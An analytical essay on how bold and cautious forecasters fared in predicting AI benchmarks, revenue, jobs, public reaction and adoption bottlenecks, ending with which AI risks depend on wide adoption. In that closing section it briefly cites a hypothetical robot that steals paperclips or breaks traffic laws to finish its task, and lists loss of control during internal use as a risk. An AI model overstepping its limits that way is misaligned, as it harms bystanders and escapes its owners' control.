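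Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress. So if AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030, economists who foresaw it and those who didn't will still disagree about growth.

### Jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked about the *labour force participation rate*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median superforecaster and the median member of the public both expected 62% at the start of 2030. AI experts expected 61.1% and economists expected 61%.

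The rate had fallen to 62% by February 2026, almost four years before the date the forecasts were for. At that pace, it would fall to just under 60% by early 2030, below every group's median. But thirteen months is a short period, and the rate could recover. Some of the fall may also have happened before people answered the survey. For now, the two groups that expected the least change look too cautious, and the economists look closer to right.

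AI may not be the cause of the decline in participation, which has been falling for two decades, largely because the population is ageing. Even when forecasting for 2050 and assuming rapid AI progress, economists attributed only about half of the expected decline to AI.

There is no sign of mass layoffs. Employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, and hired about 5.4 million. But businesses increased their output at an annualised rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while total hours worked rose by only 0.1%, according to The Tribune. That could mean AI is letting firms grow without adding workers, but productivity sometimes surges for other reasons.

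Layoff figures would miss a firm that keeps its current staff and stops recruiting graduates. The strongest evidence of harm from AI is about young workers like these. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%, in an update titled *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*

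A relative gap in employment can overstate job losses. Suppose young people's employment in exposed jobs falls from 100,000 to 90,000, while employment in a comparison group rises from 100,000 to 111,000. The gap is then 19%, but the exposed group has lost only 10,000 jobs, or 10%. The number lost to AI could be smaller still if the exposed industries were shrinking for other reasons.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think AI is a likely cause, because the decline followed the spread of generative AI and was concentrated among young people in exposed jobs. Pay in those jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and using AI for work they used to give to beginners.

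Other economists doubt this. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the decline should be steeper at firms that use it. A broader fall in demand for what these industries sell could produce the same pattern. Also in 2025, Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of US occupations had barely changed.

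The Danish result is the more serious challenge, because stability across all occupations could easily hide a problem among young people in a few of them. Still, it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that already does. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and a study from 2025 can't cover the more capable agents that firms have started using since.

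The economists did not expect the jobs most exposed to AI to do worse than others. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI, on a standard measure, and whether economists expected it to grow by 2030. The median economist also expected white-collar jobs to rise slightly, from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 21% in 2030. If AI is causing the gap among young workers, and the gap spreads to older ones, that forecast will prove too cautious.

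## Did bolder forecasters do worse on adoption and impact?

Bolder forecasters were worse at predicting how the public and governments would react to AI, and how much AI would speed up work in 2025. They predicted revenue more accurately than people who expected less of it. Most other questions about adoption and impact don't yet allow a fair comparison, because bold and cautious forecasters rarely answered the same ones.

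Accurate cautious forecasts are evidence in favour of caution only if bolder forecasts were further from the truth. Suppose a cautious forecaster predicts that 12% of law firms will use AI next January, a bold one predicts 22%, and the actual figure is 17%. Both are off by five percentage points, so the result favours neither.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a leading AI company in 2027 and far exceeds human abilities within months.

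The story contains many dated numbers, so it is unusually easy to check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they predicted for 2025. At that pace, a development predicted for ten months after publication would take about 15 months. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged each category first to keep computing from dominating the estimate. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%.

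| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when they made the forecast. They expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. Faulty problems in the test explain some of that miss. Their revenue forecast was slightly too low. On these two items, bold forecasters overestimated progress on a benchmark and underestimated a real-world outcome, which is the opposite of what defenders of caution would predict.

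The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Lifland attributed this mostly to a wrong starting estimate. He and Kokotajlo made the forecast before METR's trial with software developers came out, and they later concluded that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought. They still think the benefit grew about as fast as they predicted. But they overestimated how useful AI was at work in 2025, as did the economists and AI experts in METR's survey.

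They were more careful about adoption. They predicted that in 2025 AI agents for everyday tasks, such as ordering food, would "struggle to get widespread usage" and that specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. They graded both predictions as correct.

In a comment on a sceptic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), Lifland also wrote that *AI 2027* was roughly his "80th percentile" for aggressiveness. This means he thought there was about an 80% chance that reality would be slower than the story. Progress at 65% of the story's pace fits that forecast, and would count against him only if he had presented the story as his median.

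*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a second grading in August 2026 put the pace at 70% to 90%, which Kokotajlo summarized as 75%. Some of the increase may have come from the graders dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified.

### Bold forecasts of revenue

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, thought a single big technology company could plausibly reach an annual revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for its analysis, called revenue his "clearest miss" because the best available figure was $60 billion.

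Later figures confirm that Aschenbrenner's $100 billion was too high, at least for companies that specialise in AI. Anthropic's sales annualise to about $46 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $68 billion for the third, so its mid-year run rate was somewhere between. His figure was about 1.5 to 2.2 times that. Big cloud companies also earn money by renting computing power to AI developers, and his forecast would look more accurate if all of that income were counted.

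But a more cautious method would have done no better. OpenAI's run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. Someone who expected the leading company's revenue to triple every year would have forecast about $29 billion for mid-2026, roughly 40% to 60% of Anthropic's actual figure. Aschenbrenner's forecast was too high by about the same factor, and he made it half a year earlier. If Anthropic keeps growing at its third-quarter pace, it will pass $100 billion in December 2026, about six months later than he predicted.

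*AI 2027*, a bold forecast, was too low on revenue and too high on valuation. It forecast that the leading AI company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026. Anthropic's revenue was already $71 billion at the end of September, but its proposed share sale valued it at about $1.02 trillion at most, less than half the forecast.

The forecast for 2027 is one of the few on a question that a sceptic also answered. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called it implausible that OpenAI's revenue would reach $140 billion that year, because OpenAI expected to pass $125 billion only in 2029. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would pass a run rate of $140 billion in March 2027. OpenAI's revenue stayed at about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026 and would have to nearly triple. The scenario's leading company is fictional, so the forecast could be right about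 whichever company leads even if the sceptic is right about OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that even good forecasters with high expectations found revenue hard to predict. According to Epoch AI, she came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Yet she predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $17 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. On Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose to $81 billion by the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $131 billion, even without xAI, so her median will probably be too low again.

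### What company leaders said about agents and jobs

The chief executives of AI companies made some of the boldest public predictions about work. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The prediction is hard to prove wrong because he said only that this might happen. Coding agents did become popular. The AI Futures Project quotes a statement from September 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Code had a revenue run rate above $500 million and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. There is much less evidence that agents changed what companies produced in 2025. The results of METR's second trial, which began that August, were consistent with AI having no effect on developers' speed.

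In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on an anonymous website, marks this as failed. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, but if he meant code in general, he was almost certainly wrong. In early 2026, months after his deadline, AI assisted only 11.8% of work hours in American computer and mathematical jobs. AI's share of the code would be higher than its share of the hours, because an agent can write a lot of code quickly, but it is very unlikely to have reached 90%.

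Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs runs until 2030. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. So far there is little sign of losses on that scale. Intelligibberish reports that employers attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, about 4.5% of all job cuts. When New York asked companies to disclose whether automation had caused their layoffs, none of the 160 that filed said yes. Neither figure is reliable, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or may not want to admit to a state government that they are replacing people.

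Anthropic has also predicted that by early 2027, AI will be able to do most white-collar work that people can do remotely. This prediction is about capability, so it could come true even if companies didn't use AI for that work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes judging the prediction at the start of July 2027, and its author expects it to have clearly failed by then.

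These leaders don't represent bold forecasters in general very well. They sell AI and raise money from investors who hope it will transform the economy, so they have reasons to make striking claims. Their wrong forecasts about agents and code are stronger evidence against trusting company leaders than against trusting others who expect fast adoption.

### Public and political reactions

Bold forecasts failed most clearly on public concern. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was 0.625%, up from about 0.4% in 2024. Respondents therefore expected at least six times the rise that occurred, and a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate.

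Some respondents who gave much higher answers, above 5%, expected job losses and fears about AI safety to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that most people picked a small round number without much thought. Respondents still allowed for being wrong, since 73% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same mistake. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they call public attention their "biggest predictive error", though they wonder whether they chose a bad measure. Respondents to the poll name a single top problem, so it doesn't count voters who worry a lot about AI but more about prices. Cotra, whose forecast was also somewhat too high, would rather track where AI ranks among people's concerns. A better measure might well show a larger rise, but the forecasters knew the poll's question.

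Their forecasts of government action have fared badly too. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and put much more effort into acquiring computing power. The forecasters now say this has probably not happened. Dubach's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) found a similar split in Aschenbrenner's record. By May 2026, eight of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, and eight about politics and the economy had proved false. For example, Aschenbrenner expected natural gas to power the largest data centres, and Meta later ordered ten gas plants for one site (Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

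Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 fits this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the post's author helped write *AI 2027*. But Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021.

Caution would not have helped forecasters with every social effect. AI as Normal Technology, which expects AI to spread slowly, points out that AI manipulation of elections has not materialised as many people predicted. It also says that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. A forecaster who expected little change would have been right about elections but would not have foreseen how popular companions became.

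### A longer record

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

The authors also break down their record by topic for predictions up to 2024. Ten predictions concerned industry, including adoption, products and what companies would do. Seven of these were hits, one was partly right and two were misses. The authors did worse on research, with nine hits out of 16, and worse still on investment, with one out of four. This is the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters predicted technical progress well but overestimated its use, but ten predictions is a small sample, and the authors grade themselves.

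The *State of AI Report*'s predictions may not have been very bold, either. In late 2020, 31 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) expected the report to count about four of that year's eight predictions as true. It later counted five. The misses also went in both directions. The report was too early in predicting that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and too cautious in predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

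### When both sides answered the same question

Epoch AI compared respondents within the AI Digest survey by their timelines, but the scores cover only the five benchmarks, so they can't show which group was better at forecasting revenue or public concern. On the benchmarks, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The group with longer timelines was also hardly cautious, since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040.

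The table lists questions on adoption and impact that have both a bolder and a more cautious answer. Where no cautious group took part, it uses a no-change forecast as the cautious answer.

| Question | Bolder answer | More cautious answer | Outcome or latest figure | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $6.4 billion (no change) | $30.4 billion | Bolder |
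| Americans who name technology as the top problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.4% (no change) | 0.625% | Cautious |
| Minutes for a 100-minute task with AI, early 2025 | 61 to 62 | 100 (no change) | 119 | Cautious |
| US productivity growth per year, 2020s | above 1.8% | 1.8% or less | 2.2% so far | Bolder |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2% | 1.4% on one projection | Cautious |

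Only the top three questions have resolved, and none of them compares cautious people with bold ones, because the cautious answer in each comes from a mechanical rule that predicts no change. Superforecasters might have expected some growth in revenue and public concern, and some benefit from AI coding tools, so we can't credit them with the two questions the no-change forecast won or blame them for the one it lost.

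Driverless taxis will provide such a test in January 2028. Several claims in *My AI Predictions for 2027* can be checked at about the same time, including that AI will not have taken many jobs outside a few fields or substantially sped up software projects. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI is producing video games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. The two sides are closer than they seem, though, since Lifland commented that, in his median case, he agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions.

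## Why would the same habit fail on some questions and succeed on others?

A forecaster who always expects too little growth will be badly wrong about things that grow fast and nearly right about things that grow slowly. This could explain why cautious forecasts failed on benchmarks and did better on adoption, even if the forecasters had no special understanding of adoption. They may instead have known that firms would be slow to use AI, or they may have been lucky in which questions they were asked.

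### One habit applied to fast and slow growth

Suppose a forecaster always expects half as many doublings as actually occur. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which means three doublings a year, or eightfold growth. He expects one and a half doublings, or growth of 2.8 times. Halving growth on a logarithmic scale is the same as taking its square root, so

forecast growth = √(actual growth).

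This rule is an illustration and was not fitted to anyone's forecasts. The table applies it to three growth rates close to those in the real data.

| Quantity | Actual growth in a year | Forecast growth | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons | 8 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 4.75 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 |
| Share of US firms that use AI | 1.35 times | 1.16 times | 1.16 |

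If 18% of firms used AI at the start of the year, about 24% would use it at the end, but he would have forecast 21%. A change in the survey's method could easily hide that error of three percentage points, but nobody would overlook his error on time horizons.

But all three forecasts are off by the same amount of time. If growth is steady, each quantity reaches his year-end forecast after six months. His adoption forecast looks better only because the share of firms using AI changes little in six months.

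His adoption forecasts would also get worse over longer periods. Growth of 35% a year for five years multiplies a quantity by about 4.5, but he would expect it to multiply by 2.1. That miss is almost as large as his one-year miss on revenue. Growth in the real share of firms would probably slow before then, since 18% would have become 81%, but the example shows why this kind of forecaster looks more accurate than he is in early results.

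Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, describe a similar habit in experiments. People who forecast from a series of past values guess too low when the series is rising and too high when it is falling. One possible reason is that they start from the last value and adjust too little (status-quo anchoring). Another is that they move their forecasts towards the average of the trends they have seen in the experiment. A third is that they may have adapted to the trends they usually meet in the world, in which case the habit would work well except on unusual trends.

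These explanations have different consequences for slow growth. An anchored forecaster underestimates growth in every rising series, while one who leans towards an average trend underestimates fast growth and overestimates slow growth. For example, a forecaster who gives equal weight to the true growth rate and to a "typical" doubling each year will forecast fourfold growth for time horizons, which is half the actual growth. For the share of firms that use AI, the same forecaster will predict growth of about 1.6 times, which is too high. LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work hours fits leaning towards an average better than anchoring, because the panel seems to have expected use to spread faster than it did.

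### Does speed explain the real errors?

The XPT superforecasters expected even less growth than the half-growth rule would give. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms made language and vision models 2.2 to 5.6 times as efficient each year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 1.2 to 1.6 times, about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. They expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%.

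Epoch AI's figures are estimates from 2023, not outcomes, and the superforecasters' spending figure covers 2024 to 2050, long enough for growth to slow. Even so, differences in yearly growth add up quickly. Epoch AI's model of when AI will transform the economy gives a median date of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the XPT experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs.

The AI Digest survey provides a broader check because the same people forecast both fast and slow quantities. The table compares the forecasters' errors with those of the half-growth rule, using results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* A value below 1 in the third column means the forecast was too high.

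| Question | Actual growth | Outcome ÷ forecast | Half-growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 20 times | 1.02 | 4.5 |
| AI companies' revenue | 4.75 times | 1.90 | 2.2 |
| OSWorld | 3.0 times | 1.21 | 1.7 |
| Cybench | 2.3 times | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| RE-Bench | 1.9 times | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1.6 times | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 times | 0.92 | 1.2 |

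Speed of growth alone doesn't explain these errors well. FrontierMath scores grew fastest, yet the forecast was almost exact, though OpenAI's announcement of o3 during the survey helped respondents. Respondents overestimated only the two quantities that grew most slowly. The rule comes close only for revenue and Cybench.

This test isn't decisive because the respondents were bold forecasters, and a cautious group might have followed the rule more closely. Growth ratios also suit revenue better than benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100% and so can grow twentyfold only if they start very low. But the large error on revenue, a real-world outcome, is evidence against a simple split between capabilities and adoption or impact.

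### Why AI might spread slowly

Cautious forecasts of adoption could also be right for a good reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use a product, and its spread through society. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in the economy. They expect the economic effects to take decades, and they apply the same reasoning to AI's risks.

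Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, a tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Regulators demand evidence that tools will avoid such failures, and hospitals that are liable for them have their own reason to wait.

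Most office work is less dangerous, but firms still have to learn how to use AI. Much of what employees know about their work isn't written down, so a model can't learn it from documents. Privacy rules may stop a firm from sharing its data with an AI company. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades improving their systems through repeated real-world driving, while AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

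Electrification is the main historical precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they learned to do by experiment.

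AI could spread much faster than electricity because people can use it on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI doesn't mean using it, since people still have to change their habits. They also doubt Bick, Blandin and Deming's finding that workers have taken up AI as fast as they took up the personal computer. They point out that personal computers were expensive while many AI tools are free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. The objection is fair, but a technology that costs almost nothing to try does face one less obstacle.

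#### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a week. It moves ten of them to work out how to use AI, and the other 90 make 900 chairs. Output per worker falls by 10% in the firm's accounts, although the ten are building something valuable. Once their system is ready, all 100 workers make chairs again and produce 1,200 a week. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, but the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

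A no-change forecast would do well in the early years of a J-curve and badly later. Many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected this kind of delay. Some thought firms would first shift money from labour to computing and data centres, and that GDP would not benefit until productivity improved. This reason is weaker than the others they gave, because GDP includes investment in a new data centre while it is being built. The J-curve depends mainly on spending that official statistics tend to miss, such as the time employees take to learn new ways to work.

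The bottleneck argument explains why adoption is slow, but slow adoption doesn't show that cautious forecasters foresaw the bottlenecks. An anchored forecaster who had never thought about liability or factory layouts would have given similar answers.

### From writing code to releasing software

Software development offers the best direct evidence of bottlenecks, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they started using AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

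The study covered three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Stage | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
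| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think that human work slows the later stages, since someone still has to review the code, fix it and decide what to publish. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

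With the values that fit the autocomplete data best, and with human effort unchanged, their model comes to

growth at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where x is growth at the stage before. If AI doubles the amount of code, output at the next stage rises by 43%. If it multiplies the code by ten, output rises by 59%, and even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. The model is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues say themselves, but it shows how an enormous gain in one ability can have a modest effect on the finished product.

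The contrast between 180% and 30% is somewhat exaggerated. The commit figure includes autonomous agents, but the release figure doesn't, because those agents can't publish releases. For interactive agents alone, commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%. The release figures also come from the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they started using the tool. The gap is still large after allowing for both problems.

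Some of the extra activity may have happened because developers take up new tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other raised commits by 23%, far less than the interactive agents.

Finished software doesn't always attract users. About 100,000 new apps a month were appearing in Apple's App Store by April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Yet the new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have had time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

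Given these results, a cautious forecaster who expected little change would have been badly wrong about coding activity but almost exactly right about app use. A forecaster who expected releases to rise as fast as commits would also have been wrong.

The bottleneck is also moving. Autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits, because they can prepare a whole change for review. Interactive agents raised commits and pull requests far more than a model based on autocomplete would predict. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If AI begins to do most of the reviewing as well, releases could catch up quickly, and forecasts based on today's bottlenecks would be too low.

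### Chance and the choice of questions

The XPT shows how much a forecaster's record depends on the questions. Individual participants failed to beat the mechanical forecasts partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

On such questions, even a sensible forecaster has almost no chance of beating the no-change forecast. Suppose the question is whether a country will use a nuclear weapon this year. Her forecast is 2%, and the no-change forecast is 0%. If the country doesn't use one, her Brier score is 0.0004 and the no-change forecast gets a perfect 0. She scores slightly worse each year until the event occurs, even if 2% was exactly right.

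The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. The superforecasters and experts had almost identical overall accuracy, even though the experts did much better on AI benchmarks. The experts would probably have been more accurate overall if there had been more AI questions, and the superforecasters if there had been more questions on climate technology.

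Chance is a poor explanation for the benchmark errors, because superforecasters underestimated progress in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT. It is a much more plausible explanation for cautious forecasters' success on adoption and impact. Only three of those questions have resolved and can be used to compare cautious forecasts with bolder ones. A no-change forecast was more accurate on two of the three, and it would do at least that well half the time if each result were decided by a coin toss.

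Question wording could also create a false difference between capability and impact. Forecasting sites need outcomes that nobody can dispute, so they often define AI progress by narrow skills such as passing exams. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters gave a 95% chance by 2040. Parity here requires AI to match people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. AI developers can easily train on such tasks and measure their progress, so these questions may favour the abilities that improve fastest.

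Older forecasts can't settle this question. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most could not be compared with any simple baseline.

### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups in the XPT were too optimistic about carbon capture and green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity). Anchoring on the present can't explain this. Forecasters who anchored on the present, or who assumed that a falling price would fall more slowly, would have expected green hydrogen to stay expensive.

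The forecasters may have relied on announced projects instead. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 hydrogen projects over three years. Developers finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity they had announced for 2023. In more recent IEA data, reported in IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, the share was 4%, or 0.5 of about 12 gigawatts. Meanwhile, the capacity announced for 2030 almost tripled, so a forecaster who followed the news would have seen an industry growing very fast.

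Nobody has tested this explanation on the XPT forecasts, and the hydrogen question was about cost, not capacity. But cost and capacity are related, since producers usually cut costs by building more. A forecast of AI data-centre capacity based on companies' announcements would also be too high if the companies delayed or cancelled as many projects as hydrogen developers did.

Forecasts of clean energy can also be too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in an Oxford thesis, writes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Wagenvoort finds that standard methods of fitting this curve tend to put the ceiling too low, which lowers the forecasts. Forecasters who use these methods could therefore underestimate AI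 adoption even if they aren't anchored.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate a general forecasting habit from knowledge about AI. Researchers could show forecasters the same rising chart, telling half that it shows a benchmark score and half that it shows the share of hospitals using AI. People who habitually expect trends to slow should give the same forecast under either label, while those who know about bottlenecks to adoption should expect slower growth for the hospitals.

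Real forecasts could provide similar evidence if surveys asked forecasters about several settings at once. AI has spread faster at home than at work, which is consistent with the bottleneck argument. Cautious forecasters who understood the bottlenecks would have expected fast growth at home and slow growth in hospitals, while anchored forecasters would have expected little growth in either. LEAP's questions on work hours and companionship come close to this comparison, but they measure use in very different ways.

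Comparing errors over time would also help distinguish the two explanations. If forecasters expect too little growth every year, their adoption forecasts for 2030 should miss by more than their forecasts for 2027. If they understand the bottlenecks, their errors should stay small, and they should raise their forecasts when a bottleneck weakens, for example if releases start to rise as fast as commits because AI has taken over code review.

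Only more resolved questions can rule out luck. If cautious forecasters had no advantage on adoption, they would beat bolder ones on 15 or more of 20 unrelated questions only about 2% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and prediction markets.

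## Which AI risks depend on wide adoption?

Slow adoption lowers the risk of harms that require many people or institutions to use AI, such as mass unemployment. It protects much less against harms that a few people or a single AI company could cause. Even if cautious forecasters judge adoption well, and for good reasons, their record supports low risk estimates only for the first kind of harm.

### How much adoption each risk needs

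The table sorts risks by who would have to use AI before the harm could happen.

| Risk | Who has to use AI first | How much slow adoption helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Firms across most of the economy | A lot |
| Society-wide dependence on AI | Most large institutions | A lot |
| Accidents in hospitals, transport or power supply | Organisations in that sector | A lot |
| Reckless government or military use | A few officials or commanders | Little |
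| Misuse, such as cyberattacks | A few people with bad intentions | Little |
| Runaway AI research | One AI company | Very little |
| Loss of control during tests or internal use | One AI company | Very little |

Large job losses and national dependence on AI both require wide adoption. An AI system that could do everything an accountant does would put few accountants out of work if only one firm in twenty used it, and a country depends on AI only once its hospitals, banks and ministries can no longer manage without it. Criminal misuse doesn't require wide adoption, because a few criminals can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

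Slow adoption could even make misuse worse. If attackers start using a new model within days, but a hospital takes two years to adopt AI for finding its own security flaws, the attackers have a two-year advantage.

Slow adoption could also slow AI research indirectly, by leaving AI companies with less money to spend on computing. There is little sign of this so far, since the leading companies' revenue has grown much faster than the use of AI at work.

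### Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and the replies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about slow adoption to several of AI's risks. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. Before an organisation lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to do well on less important ones. They give the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole the paperclips or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important.

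Regulation adds to this protection. Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a big part of why it fell behind. They acknowledge that regulators could act too late if AI spread very quickly through high-stakes work, so they think it is important to track the speed of adoption. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

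Kapoor and Narayanan do not extend their argument about slow diffusion to misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that only their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

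Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders can keep up with people who misuse AI if governments and companies invest enough. For years, anyone has been able to download software that finds security flaws far faster than a person can, and defenders have made good use of it. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early computer worms completely upset the balance for a time, and that AI might do so again. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. People can reasonably disagree about whether defenders will keep up, but forecasts of AI use in offices are very weak evidence either way.

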